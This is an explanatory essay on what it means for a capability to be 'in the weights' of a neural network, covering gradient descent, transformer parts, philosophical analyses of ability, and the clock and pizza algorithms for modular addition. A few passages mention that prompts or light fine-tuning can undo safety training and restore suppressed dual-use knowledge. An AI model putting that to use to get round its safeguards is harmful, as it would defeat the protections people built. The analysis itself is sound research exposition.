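# How capabilities acquired in training relate to the weights that realise them

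## Weights, training and the questions asked about them

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called *weights*, or parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the network. A trained network can do things that no programmer spelled out, such as adding two-digit numbers or finding a bug in code, and the usual explanation is that the capability is "in the weights". In one sense that has to be true, since the weights are what training changes. But people use the phrase for several different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

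### A function with numbers in it

A network's architecture and weights together determine the function it computes. The *architecture* specifies which operations the network carries out, in what order, and where the weights enter. The weights are the values used in those operations. The smallest possible network has one weight, *w*, and its architecture is "multiply the input by *w*". It halves its input when *w* = 0.5 and triples it when *w* = 3, so the same architecture can compute different functions.

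Large networks have longer recipes and many more weights, but the division is the same. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) describes a family of six openly released language models, ranging from 1.08 billion to 379 billion weights. The final weights of the largest take up 758 gigabytes, or about two bytes per weight, and anyone with those files and the architecture has the model.

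*Activations* are the intermediate results that a network computes afresh for each input. They are easy to confuse with weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 2 and then multiplies the result by 3. The weights are 2 and 3. An input of 1 gives an activation of 2 and an output of 6, while an input of 5 gives an activation of 10 and an output of 30. If an experimenter overwrites the activation with zero, the output is zero too, but the weights are still 2 and 3. In many experiments on capabilities, researchers change activations in this way and then draw conclusions about weights.

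### One step of gradient descent

Training usually starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, using a method called *gradient descent*. An example with a single weight is enough to show how it works.

Take the one-weight network again, with *w* = 0.5. The training example has an input of 2 and a target of 3. The network outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is 2 too low, so the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The next thing to find is how the error would respond to a small change in *w*. The error is (2*w* − 3)², and its derivative with respect to *w* is 2 × (2*w* − 3) × 2, which at *w* = 0.5 comes to −8. The minus sign means that raising *w* lowers the error. Gradient descent therefore moves *w* against the derivative, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate, here 0.1:

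new *w* = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3

The output is now 2.6, and the squared error has dropped from 4 to 0.16. A second step on the same example takes *w* to 1.46, and further steps bring it closer to 1.5, where the error is zero. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step would have been too large, taking *w* well past 1.5 to 2.9 and raising the squared error to 7.84.

The idea is the same with billions of weights. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and computes one derivative for every weight. Training then adjusts all the weights at once, usually based on a small random batch of examples rather than the whole dataset. Each weight moves in whichever direction reduces the error on that batch, and nothing in ordinary training assigns a capability to a particular place in the network. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment where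 a capability is located, even when they wrote the training code.

For a language model, the examples are pieces of text, cut into words and fragments of words called *tokens*. The input is a sequence of tokens, and the target is the token that comes next. The network outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary (250,624 tokens in five of the six K2-Horizon models), and the error is large when the correct token scores low relative to the others.

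### The parts that experiments act on

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, an architecture that stacks many similar layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, describe its computation as a running sum. For each token in the input the network keeps a list of numbers, 6,144 of them in the largest K2-Horizon model, and each layer adds something to that list. This running list is the *residual stream*. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

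stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The stream at any depth is the token's starting values plus everything the layers have added so far. This makes it fairly easy to subtract one part's contribution and see what happens. The subtraction doesn't quite isolate that part's effect, because later layers take the altered stream as input and their contributions change too.

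The attention output is the sum of the outputs of components called *attention heads*, which move information between tokens. A head computes how much each token in view should count for the current one, mixes information from those tokens in those proportions, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Two of a head's four blocks of weights set the proportions, and the other two set what information it passes on.

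The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one token's stream at a time and consists of *neurons*. In the standard version, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function (for example, one that turns negative values into zero), and adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the stream in proportion to the result. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of how attention heads and MLPs divide the work. An attention head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one token's stream, and an MLP layer then combines them into a stronger representation of that particular bridge. Barez and colleagues likewise say that MLPs often retrieve facts, but they use qualifiers like "primarily" and "often" because this split is only a tendency.

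The smallest K2-Horizon model has 28 layers with 32 heads each, or 896 heads in total, and about 143,000 MLP neurons. Experimenters like to work at this level partly because these numbers are more manageable than a billion weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses heads and individual neurons as its basic units for interventions on both activations and weights. An experimenter can replace a head's output during a single run, or replace the head's weights, which changes every later run.

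### Stages of training

Developers train a language model in phases, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines the phases by their data. *Pretraining* uses a massive and diverse body of text, and *post-training* uses a far smaller and usually narrower dataset. *Mid-training* is whatever comes in between, and its data typically includes more code, mathematics and instructions.

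The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens and mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion more. Post-training then used two methods that recur throughout research on capabilities. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, for instance with a search engine or a simulated customer, an automatic check scores the outcome, and the update makes successful behaviour more likely. This does not require a target token to imitate. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, here demonstrations of the desired behaviour. The fine-tuning took 330 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of the number used in pretraining.

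A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during training. The K2 Team published 380 checkpoints across the six models. Researchers can use them to test the same network before and after a phase of training and see what changed.

However, the names of the training phases are a poor guide to what a model learned in them. Much of K2-Horizon's pretraining data was synthetic text about reasoning and planning, and from the start of mid-training its developers included records of agents carrying out tasks, which others might have kept for post-training. If a model first does well on such tasks after reinforcement learning, the capability may still have come from an earlier phase.

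### Four questions in one phrase

Suppose someone says that a model's arithmetic is in its weights. Take a capability, for now, as something that a model would reliably succeed at under suitable conditions. The claim could then be an answer to any of these:

- Where did the capability come from?
- What in the network now produces it?
- Is that confined to a small part of the network?
- Could the capability be had without these particular weights?

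A capability's origin lies in the model's training history, which includes the starting weights, the data and their order, the objective and the optimiser's steps. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue for studying training as well as its end product, and they separate why certain computations developed from which computations a model performs. They complain that most work on the internals of networks addresses only the second question, often using a single checkpoint of a single model. A researcher can trace a computation through such a checkpoint step by step and still not know whether another training run, with different random starting weights, would have produced it.

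A capability's *mechanism* is the computation inside the network that now produces it, leading from input to answer. A description of the mechanism doesn't include the history of how the network was trained. Someone who had only the weight files, and didn't know how they were made, could in principle work out the mechanism in full.

A mechanism might use the whole network or very little of it. According to *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026), a series of studies has found capabilities such as mathematical reasoning and coding in small subsets of the weights, usually on the evidence that removing the subset damages that one capability and largely spares general language ability. The claim that a capability is "confined" to part of a network is ambiguous, because it can mean that the capability can be read from that part, depends causally on it, or can be edited through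 it.

Locating a capability in the weights is also difficult because a part of the model can affect the capability by interfering with it. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) set the outputs of at most three attention heads to zero and left all other weights unchanged. In SmolLM3, a model of about three billion weights, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5% on 1,000 arithmetic problems that had not been used to choose the heads. Gains on most of their other tasks and models were much smaller, between one and three percentage points. They caution that removing a head measures the effect of its removal and does not reveal what the head was computing.

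The remaining question is whether the capability needs these particular weights. In the toy case it does not, because a network with the single weight 1.5 gives the same output for every input as a network that multiplies by 3 and then by 0.5, though the two have no weight in common. For language models, experiments can address the question. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) examines whether one can isolate a capability in one model and transfer it to another without further training by gradient descent.

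### Three ways to separate a capability from its weights

"Separable" can mean three things, and each calls for its own kind of experiment.

A capability is *removable* if one can remove it from a model and leave the rest working. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a training method, developed with the research company AE Studio, in which text on virology changes only a reserved group of extra neurons. Deleting those neurons after training removed the capability about as well as never training on the text, and general performance did not suffer. The researchers tested models of up to 5 billion weights, but they measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could still help with real work in virology. They also built in the separation from the start. It is harder to say whether one can remove a capability from a model that was not prepared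 this way. In the same experiments, a technique applied after training only suppressed the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning brought it back.

A capability is *movable* if one can transfer it to another model as weights. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist version of their largest model for each of five domains, including search and tool use. They then merged the specialists' weights, in a few minutes, into one model that kept most of each one's gains. But all five specialists had started from the same checkpoint, so their weights were still closely related, and this result is weak evidence about moving a capability between unrelated models.

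A capability is *copyable* if one can reproduce it in other weights from behaviour alone. The standard technique is *distillation*, in which developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Kakugo* (2026), for instance, researchers trained a small IBM model, Granite 4 Micro, on generated and translated text to improve its command of languages with few written resources. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the technique to work on image classification in 2015 and treats it as a commercial threat, since anyone who can query a company's model over the internet can reproduce much of what it does for a fraction of the original training cost. Distillation neither requires access to the teacher's weights nor changes them. A successful copy is therefore no evidence that anyone could remove the capability from the teacher, or that the student arrives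 at its answers in the same way.

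## What it is for a model to have a capability

A test records what a model did on one occasion, with one prompt and one way of scoring the answer, but a claim that the model has a capability covers other occasions too. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish *competence*, having a capability, from *performance*, showing it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to Noam Chomsky's 1965 work and gives the example of a child who understands that other people can have false beliefs but fails a test of this because the wording of the question confuses her. Similarly, a model fresh from pretraining may be unable to answer in the format a test requires, yet still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

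One failed question is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other possible causes, such as ambiguous wording or a scoring program that misreads the answer, and treats a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test questions. This accounts for flukes but not for a prompt that makes a capable model fail every time, since that would also produce a stable pattern.

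The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model can do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts this short form of their definition. It's unclear whether a language model tries to do anything, so most of their account is about replacing "tried" with something an experimenter can check.

### What counts as success, and what counts as the model

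Harding and Sharadin ask the experimenter to choose an *operationalisation construct*, which is a way of generating queries and a success condition for each query. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as (23, 34), and the model succeeds if it outputs their sum. A *prompting strategy* turns the query into an input, for instance by inserting the numbers into "What is … + …?". Another strategy might put three worked examples before the same question.

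A construct can be a poor match for the capability. If we want to know whether someone can spot forged Ming vases, we may not learn much by testing them on vases from another dynasty. A benchmark is a construct fixed as one dataset and one score. Harding and Sharadin don't define capabilities by benchmarks, partly because most capabilities have no benchmark.

Harding and Sharadin identify the model with only its weights and architecture. Everything else belongs to the *background conditions*: the prompt, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, the sampling procedure that picks the next token from the network's scores, and any content filters or tools. It makes sense to include the tokenizer among these conditions, even though developers train a model with one particular tokenizer, because experimenters do vary it. They cite Mirchandani and colleagues (2023), who got significantly better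 results from language models on a set of abstract puzzles by changing how the puzzles were split into tokens, and it is natural to describe this as the same model doing better.

They admit that the boundary is largely a convention. Their rule of thumb is that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model.

### A stand-in for trying

The obvious definition is that a model can do X if there are *some* background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X. Harding and Sharadin think most people in machine learning work with roughly this idea. It accounts for the case of the bad prompt, because a model that fails under one prompt may still succeed under another.

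However, it counts too many models as having a capability. Suppose the prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers correctly without doing any addition. The same problem arises over many questions, because a prompting strategy could paste the correct sum into every prompt. A model that can only copy would then count as adding with perfect reliability.

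So they put a condition inside the definition. A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following reliably holds across the queries: when aiming at X is the best explanation of the output, the output succeeds at X. Aiming here requires no intention or inner life. Harding and Sharadin propose a test with two parts:

- The output should change when the experimenter alters the input in a way that matters to X.
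- The output should stay the same when the alteration doesn't matter to X.

Changing 23 to 24 in the sum above should change the model's answer, but rewording "What is 23 + 34?" as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. A model that follows an instruction to output 57 whatever the sum fails the first part. If the prompt instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may output 57 by chance, but it fails the second part because a reworded prompt is likely to produce another number.

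To evaluate a model, the experimenter runs many queries under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs in which the model did not try to do the task, and measures the success rate among the rest. Suppose a model refuses 400 of 1,000 addition problems and gets 594 of the other 600 right. Its raw score is 59.4%, but it succeeds on 99% of the problems it tries. If it had tried only five problems and got them all right, the rate would be 100% but the evidence would be much weaker, and Harding and Sharadin warn against strong claims in such cases.

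The phrase "best explanation" is harder to define than the test suggests. Imagine a model that always outputs one less than the sum, however the question is worded. It passes both parts of the test for addition, so it seems to be aiming at addition and failing. But "it computes the sum minus one" predicts its outputs better. If the best explanation were always the one that predicted outputs most accurately, no model would ever fail at what it was aiming at, and the definition would be empty. The test therefore has to make some allowance for explanations that include mistakes, but it doesn't specify how much. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't always settle the matter, and that researchers may have to look at the computation inside the network.

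### The older argument about human abilities

Philosophers had already worked on this kind of definition for people's abilities for a century. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) traces it from G. E. Moore, who proposed in 1912 that a person can do something if she would do it if she chose to. Later versions replaced "chose" with "tried". This is the *simple conditional analysis*, and its condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for being able to do something.

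The definition leaves out abilities that people have. A good swimmer with a cramp would not swim if she tried, yet she hasn't lost the ability to swim. The cramp is a *mask*, something that blocks the exercise of an ability without removing it. Dispositions have masks too. A poison is still toxic when someone swallows it with the antidote. Jaster (2020) argues in *Agents’ Abilities* that adding "and nothing interferes" to the definition doesn't help. Either the definition has to include an endless list of possible interferences, or it means only that she would swim unless something stopped her, which is true of anyone.

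Harding and Sharadin avoid this difficulty by requiring only that the model succeed in *some* conditions, so they don't need to say which conditions are normal. This matters because there may be no normal conditions, as Kittle shows with Mary, who can memorise a pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty, who can do it only while listening to classical music. Two language models may likewise need quite different prompts. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a content filter that blocks every harmful output masks the model's capability, which would show again if someone removed the filter.

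The simple analysis also credits people with abilities they lack. In an example from Keith Lehrer, a man is so averse to red candy that he can't try to take a piece. If he tried, he would succeed, so the analysis counts him as able to take one. Roderick Chisholm made a similar point, and the *Lehrer-Chisholm objection* is the main reason many philosophers gave up on conditional analyses.

Harding and Sharadin hold that training a model on human preferences mostly leaves its capability to write hate speech intact and makes it try less often. Their reasons are that suitable prompts get around this training and that a little fine-tuning undoes it. In the terms of *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the training changes a *propensity*, a tendency that a model can have too much or too little of, whereas more of a capability always helps. But if the training worked so well that no prompt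 produced an attempt, most people would say that the model had lost the capability, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2017) propose a possible repair, which is to require that some suitable action be "practically available" to the agent. Kittle objects that the man might not know about his phobia and might sensibly decide to take a candy. Taking one would then be available in their sense, but he still couldn't do it. More generally, Kittle argues that if trying is just acting under another description, then an adequate account of being able to *try* would already be an account of being able to act, and the "if" would add nothing.

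The repair looks somewhat better for language models, because Harding and Sharadin can measure an action's availability by how probable the model makes the strings that would carry it out. A probability is not itself an ability, so the account is less circular. But the probability depends on the prompt, and under ordinary sampling nearly every string has a probability above zero, so someone has to decide which prompts count and how much probability is enough.

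The "new dispositionalists" say that an ability is a disposition to do something when one tries, but Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, find that this view inherits some of the conditional analysis's problems. Jaster's own proposal is that an ability consists in succeeding in a large enough share of possible situations. This helps in testing models because it makes abilities a matter of degree from the start.

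### Lucky guesses and lookup tables

Someone who rolls a six was, in one sense, able to roll a six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes this from a stronger sense of ability, which requires some control over the result. A model that picks every token at random is able to produce any text in the weaker sense, but has almost no ability to do so in the stronger sense.

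A model that guesses at random will probably find the right answer if it gets enough attempts. If there are 100 possible answers, each guess has a 1% chance of being right, but the chance of at least one right answer in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Finding the answer at least once is therefore poor evidence of a capability unless we also know how many attempts it took. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead uses the probability of success on a single attempt. A problem counts as within the model's capability if that probability reaches a threshold, δ, and as practically impossible if it is below a much smaller threshold, ε.

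The right threshold depends on the purpose. Jaster notes that we don't usually say a darts player can hit the bull's eye if they hit it once in a hundred throws, though in some contexts we might. For a harmful capability, Harding and Sharadin would accept a much lower threshold, since a single success may be bad enough.

A lookup table, by contrast, is completely reliable but does no arithmetic. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so a table of 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries covers every sum of two of them. If a program finds the two numbers in a question and looks up their sum, the whole system passes the test for aiming at addition, because its answer changes when a number changes but not when the question is reworded.

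So on this definition the table can add two-digit numbers, however it produces the answers. Harding and Sharadin similarly accept that a person who has memorised every Ming vase can detect forgeries by using his memory. The objection that the table isn't *really* adding is about its mechanism. The table does lack the wider capability of adding numbers of any length. A table for 20-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10³⁹ entries, far more than any network could store, so a network's success on a random sample of such sums is good evidence that it uses something other than a table.

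Partial tables and shortcuts cause more trouble in practice. Harding and Sharadin cite Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset of causes and effects. They also cite McCoy and colleagues (2019), who tested BERT, an earlier language model, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT's high scores came largely from shortcuts, such as checking whether the sentences shared most of their words, and it did worse on examples built to make the shortcuts fail. Both models had some capability, but a narrower one than the test's name suggested.

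### Calculators and whole systems

Suppose a model multiplies ten-digit numbers correctly only when it can use a calculator. The calculator is a background condition, and the definition requires only that the model succeed under *some* background conditions. Changing a digit changes the answer, but rewording the question doesn't. Read literally, the definition implies that the model can multiply ten-digit numbers.

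That's hard to accept, and the problem comes from the same generosity that made masks easy to handle. A defender could add to the success condition that the model must find the product without outside help, or could say that the capability is really "multiplying with a calculator". Either fix would work, but the experimenter has to add it. Harding and Sharadin also suggest that very elaborate scaffolding creates a new model, but a single calculator hardly seems elaborate enough.

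An experiment can at least show what the model and the calculator each contribute. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) describes a method that breaks tasks into steps and tests a model on one step with no help, with correct results for the earlier steps, and with false ones. An experimenter could similarly make the calculator return wrong products. If the model repeats them, its contribution is choosing when to call the calculator and what to enter. If it rejects badly wrong products, it can do at least some rough multiplication itself.

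Many researchers would say that this concern about the boundary is excessive. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what the AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. This definition is useful because people use whole systems, and someone who wants to know whether a product can do their accounts, or help an attacker, has no reason to exclude the calculator. It also doesn't require a theory of what it is for a model to try to do something. Kittle defends something close to it on philosophical grounds, holding that the circumstances are part of what defines an ability. On this view, multiplying with a calculator and multiplying without one are two different abilities, and the system has one that the bare model may lack.

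The drawback of the system-level definition is that changing the prompt also changes the protocol. If a model fails with one prompt and succeeds with another, the definition gives a separate result for each set-up, with no way to say that the model could do the task all along. This matters to anyone who wants to know what training put into the weights.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between *narrow* abilities, which depend only on a thing's internal make-up, and *wide* ones, which also depend on its surroundings. Both notions are useful. Exact duplicates share all their narrow abilities, so a model whose weights are copied to a computer with no calculator keeps its narrow capabilities but may lose the ability to multiply ten-digit numbers. A claim that a capability is in the weights has to be about a narrow capability, even though the weights do nothing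 until someone supplies a tokenizer and an input.

### The untrained network

The last case is a network with the architecture of a good language model but random weights. No ordinary prompt will get it to add. But with enough training it would add very well, so it "could" add in the sense that a newborn could speak Finnish.

If a model is identified with its weights, training produces a different model. If training instead counted as another background condition, an untrained network would already have every capability that some setting of its weights would give it. All networks with the same architecture would then have the same capabilities, and there would be no differences between them to explain.

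The view that changing a model's weights produces a different model is too restrictive if taken strictly. Even one step of gradient descent changes the weights, so fine-tuning could never tell us anything about the model we started with. Harding and Sharadin are less strict. If a model needs very little fine-tuning to do X, compared with the computation used in its original training, they count this as *indirect* evidence that it could do X before. They suggest that the amount of fine-tuning needed might also measure how hard the capability is to elicit.

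We can't define "very little" training by counting steps. After two steps on a single example, the one-weight network in the previous section could multiply any number by 1.5 with an error of under 3%. Before those two steps, its answers were a third of what they should have been, and nobody would say it already had the capability. Measuring training as a fraction of the original training is unreliable too. The largest K2-Horizon model's fine-tuning was short compared with its pretraining, but it used 330 billion tokens, which could easily teach a model something new.

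A better question may be how much the change could have added. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter improved SmolLM3's arithmetic just by silencing at most three attention heads. There are about 120 million ways to choose up to three of the network's 896 heads, so specifying one choice takes about 27 bits, roughly what it takes to write down three or four sums of two-digit numbers. Almost all of the arithmetic must therefore have come from the existing weights. Multiplying by 1.5, however, can be specified by a single number, which is why two steps were enough to install it.

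Fine-tuning on thousands of worked examples could itself teach a model to add, since the examples could contain a good part of the addition table. An experimenter can test the fine-tuned model on sums that the examples didn't cover, and can give the same fine-tuning to a network with random weights. If that network still can't add, the original weights must have contributed something, but perhaps only the prerequisites. A model that recognises digits and can count may learn to add very quickly even if it couldn't add before. Experiments on whether post-training creates capabilities have the same problem.

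A prompt that works on the unchanged weights is more direct evidence that the model already had the capability, provided the prompt doesn't supply the missing knowledge. If no such prompt has been found and the change to the weights is large enough to hold the capability, the claim that the model could already do it is a conjecture. How plausible it is depends on how much training was needed and what the training examples contained.

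## What it is for weights to realise a capability

If a capability is in the weights, then two models with the same architecture, under the same background conditions, can differ in that capability only if their weights differ. Philosophers call this kind of dependence *supervenience*.

The architecture and the weights fix the function a network computes. Two models with identical weights therefore give any particular answer with the same probability, though random sampling may make their answers differ on a given occasion. Their internal computations are also identical.

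Supervenience is a weak claim. It leaves open which weights matter and how many, and it would be just as true of a lookup table. It also doesn't imply that the weights *cause* anything. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that strictly speaking they don't, because a model is an abstract mathematical object and causes and effects exist only in the computer that runs it. But he accepts that the output depends on the parameters in the sense that it could have been different if they had been. That kind of dependence is enough for supervenience, and experimenters can check claims about it by running an altered copy of the model, provided the code has no bugs and the hardware works.

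### Two networks that compute exclusive-or

Weights can differ without any difference in capability, so the converse claim is false. Two very small networks are enough to show this. Their task is *exclusive-or*, which means outputting 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. Both networks have two inputs, two neurons and one output. Their neurons use the function *relu*, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

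Network A:

- h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ − 2h₂

Network B:

- h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = relu(x₂ − x₁)
- y = h₁ + h₂

| Input (x₁, x₂) | A: h₁, h₂ | A: output | B: h₁, h₂ | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both networks give the right output on all four inputs, so both can compute exclusive-or on bits, but they use different methods. In A, the first neuron's value is the number of ones in the input, and the second neuron is active only when both bits are 1. B computes x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ and adds the positive parts, so its output is the distance between x₁ and x₂.

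The networks don't compute the same function, though. At (0.5, 0.5), A's neurons have values 1 and 0, so it outputs 1, while B's neurons are both 0, so it outputs 0. This difference can't show up on the four test inputs because they contain only 0s and 1s.

Network A also shows why supervenience requires a fixed architecture. If we keep all of A's weights but remove the relu, the output becomes 2 − x₁ − x₂. The network then no longer computes exclusive-or, because it outputs 2 for (0, 0) instead of 0.

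### Weight changes that alter nothing

A and B have the same capability but different functions. It's also possible to change the weights of a network without changing its function at all. One way is to swap A's two neurons, together with the weights that lead into and out of them:

- h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂)
- y = −2h₁ + h₂

The output is the same as before for every pair of numbers, because addition doesn't depend on order. But four of the eight numbers that define the network (three for each neuron and two for the output) have changed.

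The *n* neurons in a layer can be ordered in *n*! ways, because there are *n* choices for the first place, *n* − 1 for the second, and so on. Each ordering is a different setting of the weights, as long as no two neurons are exact duplicates. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 orderings. The smallest K2-Horizon model has roughly 5,100 MLP neurons in each layer, and the number of orderings for one such layer has more than 16,000 digits.

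Rescaling also changes the weights without changing what the network computes. If we multiply the incoming weights and bias of A's second neuron by 10, it becomes relu(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10), which is ten times its old value. Changing its outgoing weight from −2 to −0.2 cancels this exactly. Any positive number would work in place of 10, so the possible weight settings form a continuous family, limited only by the precision with which a computer stores them. Rescaling works because multiplying relu's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Many smoother functions lack that property, but reordering works for all of them.

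Swapping and rescaling preserve the output for every input, so the differences they make can fairly be called superficial. They cannot turn A into B, because the two networks disagree at (0.5, 0.5). B is also not a small step away from A in a direction that preserves the capability, because averaging the two sets of weights gives a network that gets exclusive-or wrong.

### Clocks and pizzas

We chose the weights of A and B by hand, so they don't show that training ever produces such different solutions. The best-known evidence that it does comes from *modular addition*, which is addition that wraps around at some number *p*. On a clock, where *p* is 12, 10 + 3 = 1. In experiments by Neel Nanda and colleagues in 2023, which *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) summarises, a small transformer learned from 30% of the possible pairs and eventually got the other 70% right too, so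 it can't have been using a table of the sums it had seen.

Nanda and colleagues worked out that their network used what researchers now call the *clock* algorithm. It represents each number as a point on a circle, adds the two angles, and reads off the result. For 10 + 3 on a twelve-hour clock, the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network has no angles as such, only the horizontal and vertical coordinates of each point (the cosine and sine). To add angles u and v it uses the identity

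cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

and a similar one for the sine. Both require multiplying a number from one input by a number from the other. Attention can do this, since it multiplies what it takes from a token by a proportion that depends on other tokens.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and they fixed the other's attention so that it always weighted both numbers equally. Both networks learned the task and arranged the numbers in circles, but the one with constant attention used a different algorithm, which they called the *pizza*.

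The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points. For 10 + 3, the midpoint between 300° and 90° lies inside the circle, at an angle of 15° and about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling the angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. This works unless the midpoint is at the centre, because the midpoint's angle is either half the sum of the two angles or that plus 180°, and doubling turns the extra 180° into a full turn. The network can double angles without multiplying its inputs because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and relu neurons can easily produce absolute values, as they do in network B when it computes the distance between its inputs.

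The algorithm has a weakness where the two points are opposite each other. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre of the circle, and so do 2 and 8. The sums are 8 and 10, but the midpoint is the same and has no direction. This shows up in the formulas for the score that each algorithm gives to a candidate answer *c*, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

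pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when *c* is the right answer. But the pizza score also has a factor that depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are, and this factor shrinks to zero when they are opposite. The networks avoid this problem by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each, so a pair that is opposite on one circle isn't opposite on another.

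Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the two kinds of network apart. They divided the variation in the correct answer's score among input pairs with the same difference by its overall variation. This ratio was 0.85 in the network with ordinary attention, so the difference between the inputs explained little of the variation. In the network with constant attention it was 0.17. When they kept just one circle of the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, against 75% for the clock formula. With one circle, the network was 32.8% accurate and failed at particular differences between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts.

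The two networks differ slightly in architecture, but weights within a single architecture can implement either algorithm. A transformer with ordinary attention can also have constant attention. If the weights that set the proportions are all zero, every token in view counts equally, and other weights can make up for any difference in scale. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks whose attention was a mixture of ordinary and constant. They found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, with some networks in between that may have used both.

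These two algorithms cover only part of what training produced. Of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. The others used lines and more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of these for later.

### Whether the two algorithms really differ

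Some later researchers think the contrast between clock and pizza is overdrawn. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examines one of the pizza networks from Zhong and colleagues alongside a clock network and finds the same abstract algorithm in both. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4 is 5. In the networks, each group of neurons responds in a regular cycle. One group in the pizza network goes through 15 cycles over the 59 numbers, so it gives high scores to answers about four apart. Other groups have other cycles, and only the right answer scores well with all of them.

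*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a similar idea as a hypothesis. A pair of numbers corresponds to a pair of points, each on its own circle, and all such pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Modular addition maps each point on the torus to a point on a single circle. On this view, clock and pizza networks both approximate this map and differ only in their intermediate stages.

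These accounts are compatible with what Zhong and colleagues found. The networks share an algorithm under a coarse description but differ under a finer one. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the MLP doubles angles by running it on every possible input, but did not explain how its neurons do so. Even two pizza networks might therefore differ, at a still finer level, in how they double angles. How much detail we need depends on what we want to predict. The coarse description is enough to predict an intact network's answers, but to predict which sums will fail when only one circle is left, we need to know whether the network is a clock or a pizza.

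### The argument from multiple realisability

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be the same thing as a particular state of the human brain, because animals with quite different brains could be in pain as well. A capability or mental state that different physical structures can produce is *multiply realisable*. The same argument applies to weights:

1. Networks A and B can both compute exclusive-or on bits.
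2. A and B have different weights.
3. If this capability were the same thing as having A's weights, any network with the capability would have A's weights.
4. Therefore, the capability isn't the same thing as having A's weights.

The argument is valid, and we can check its first two premises by hand. It also applies to almost any network, since reordering the neurons yields a second network with different weights and the same capabilities. A's weights *realise* the capability, meaning that they are enough for it with this architecture, but they aren't necessary.

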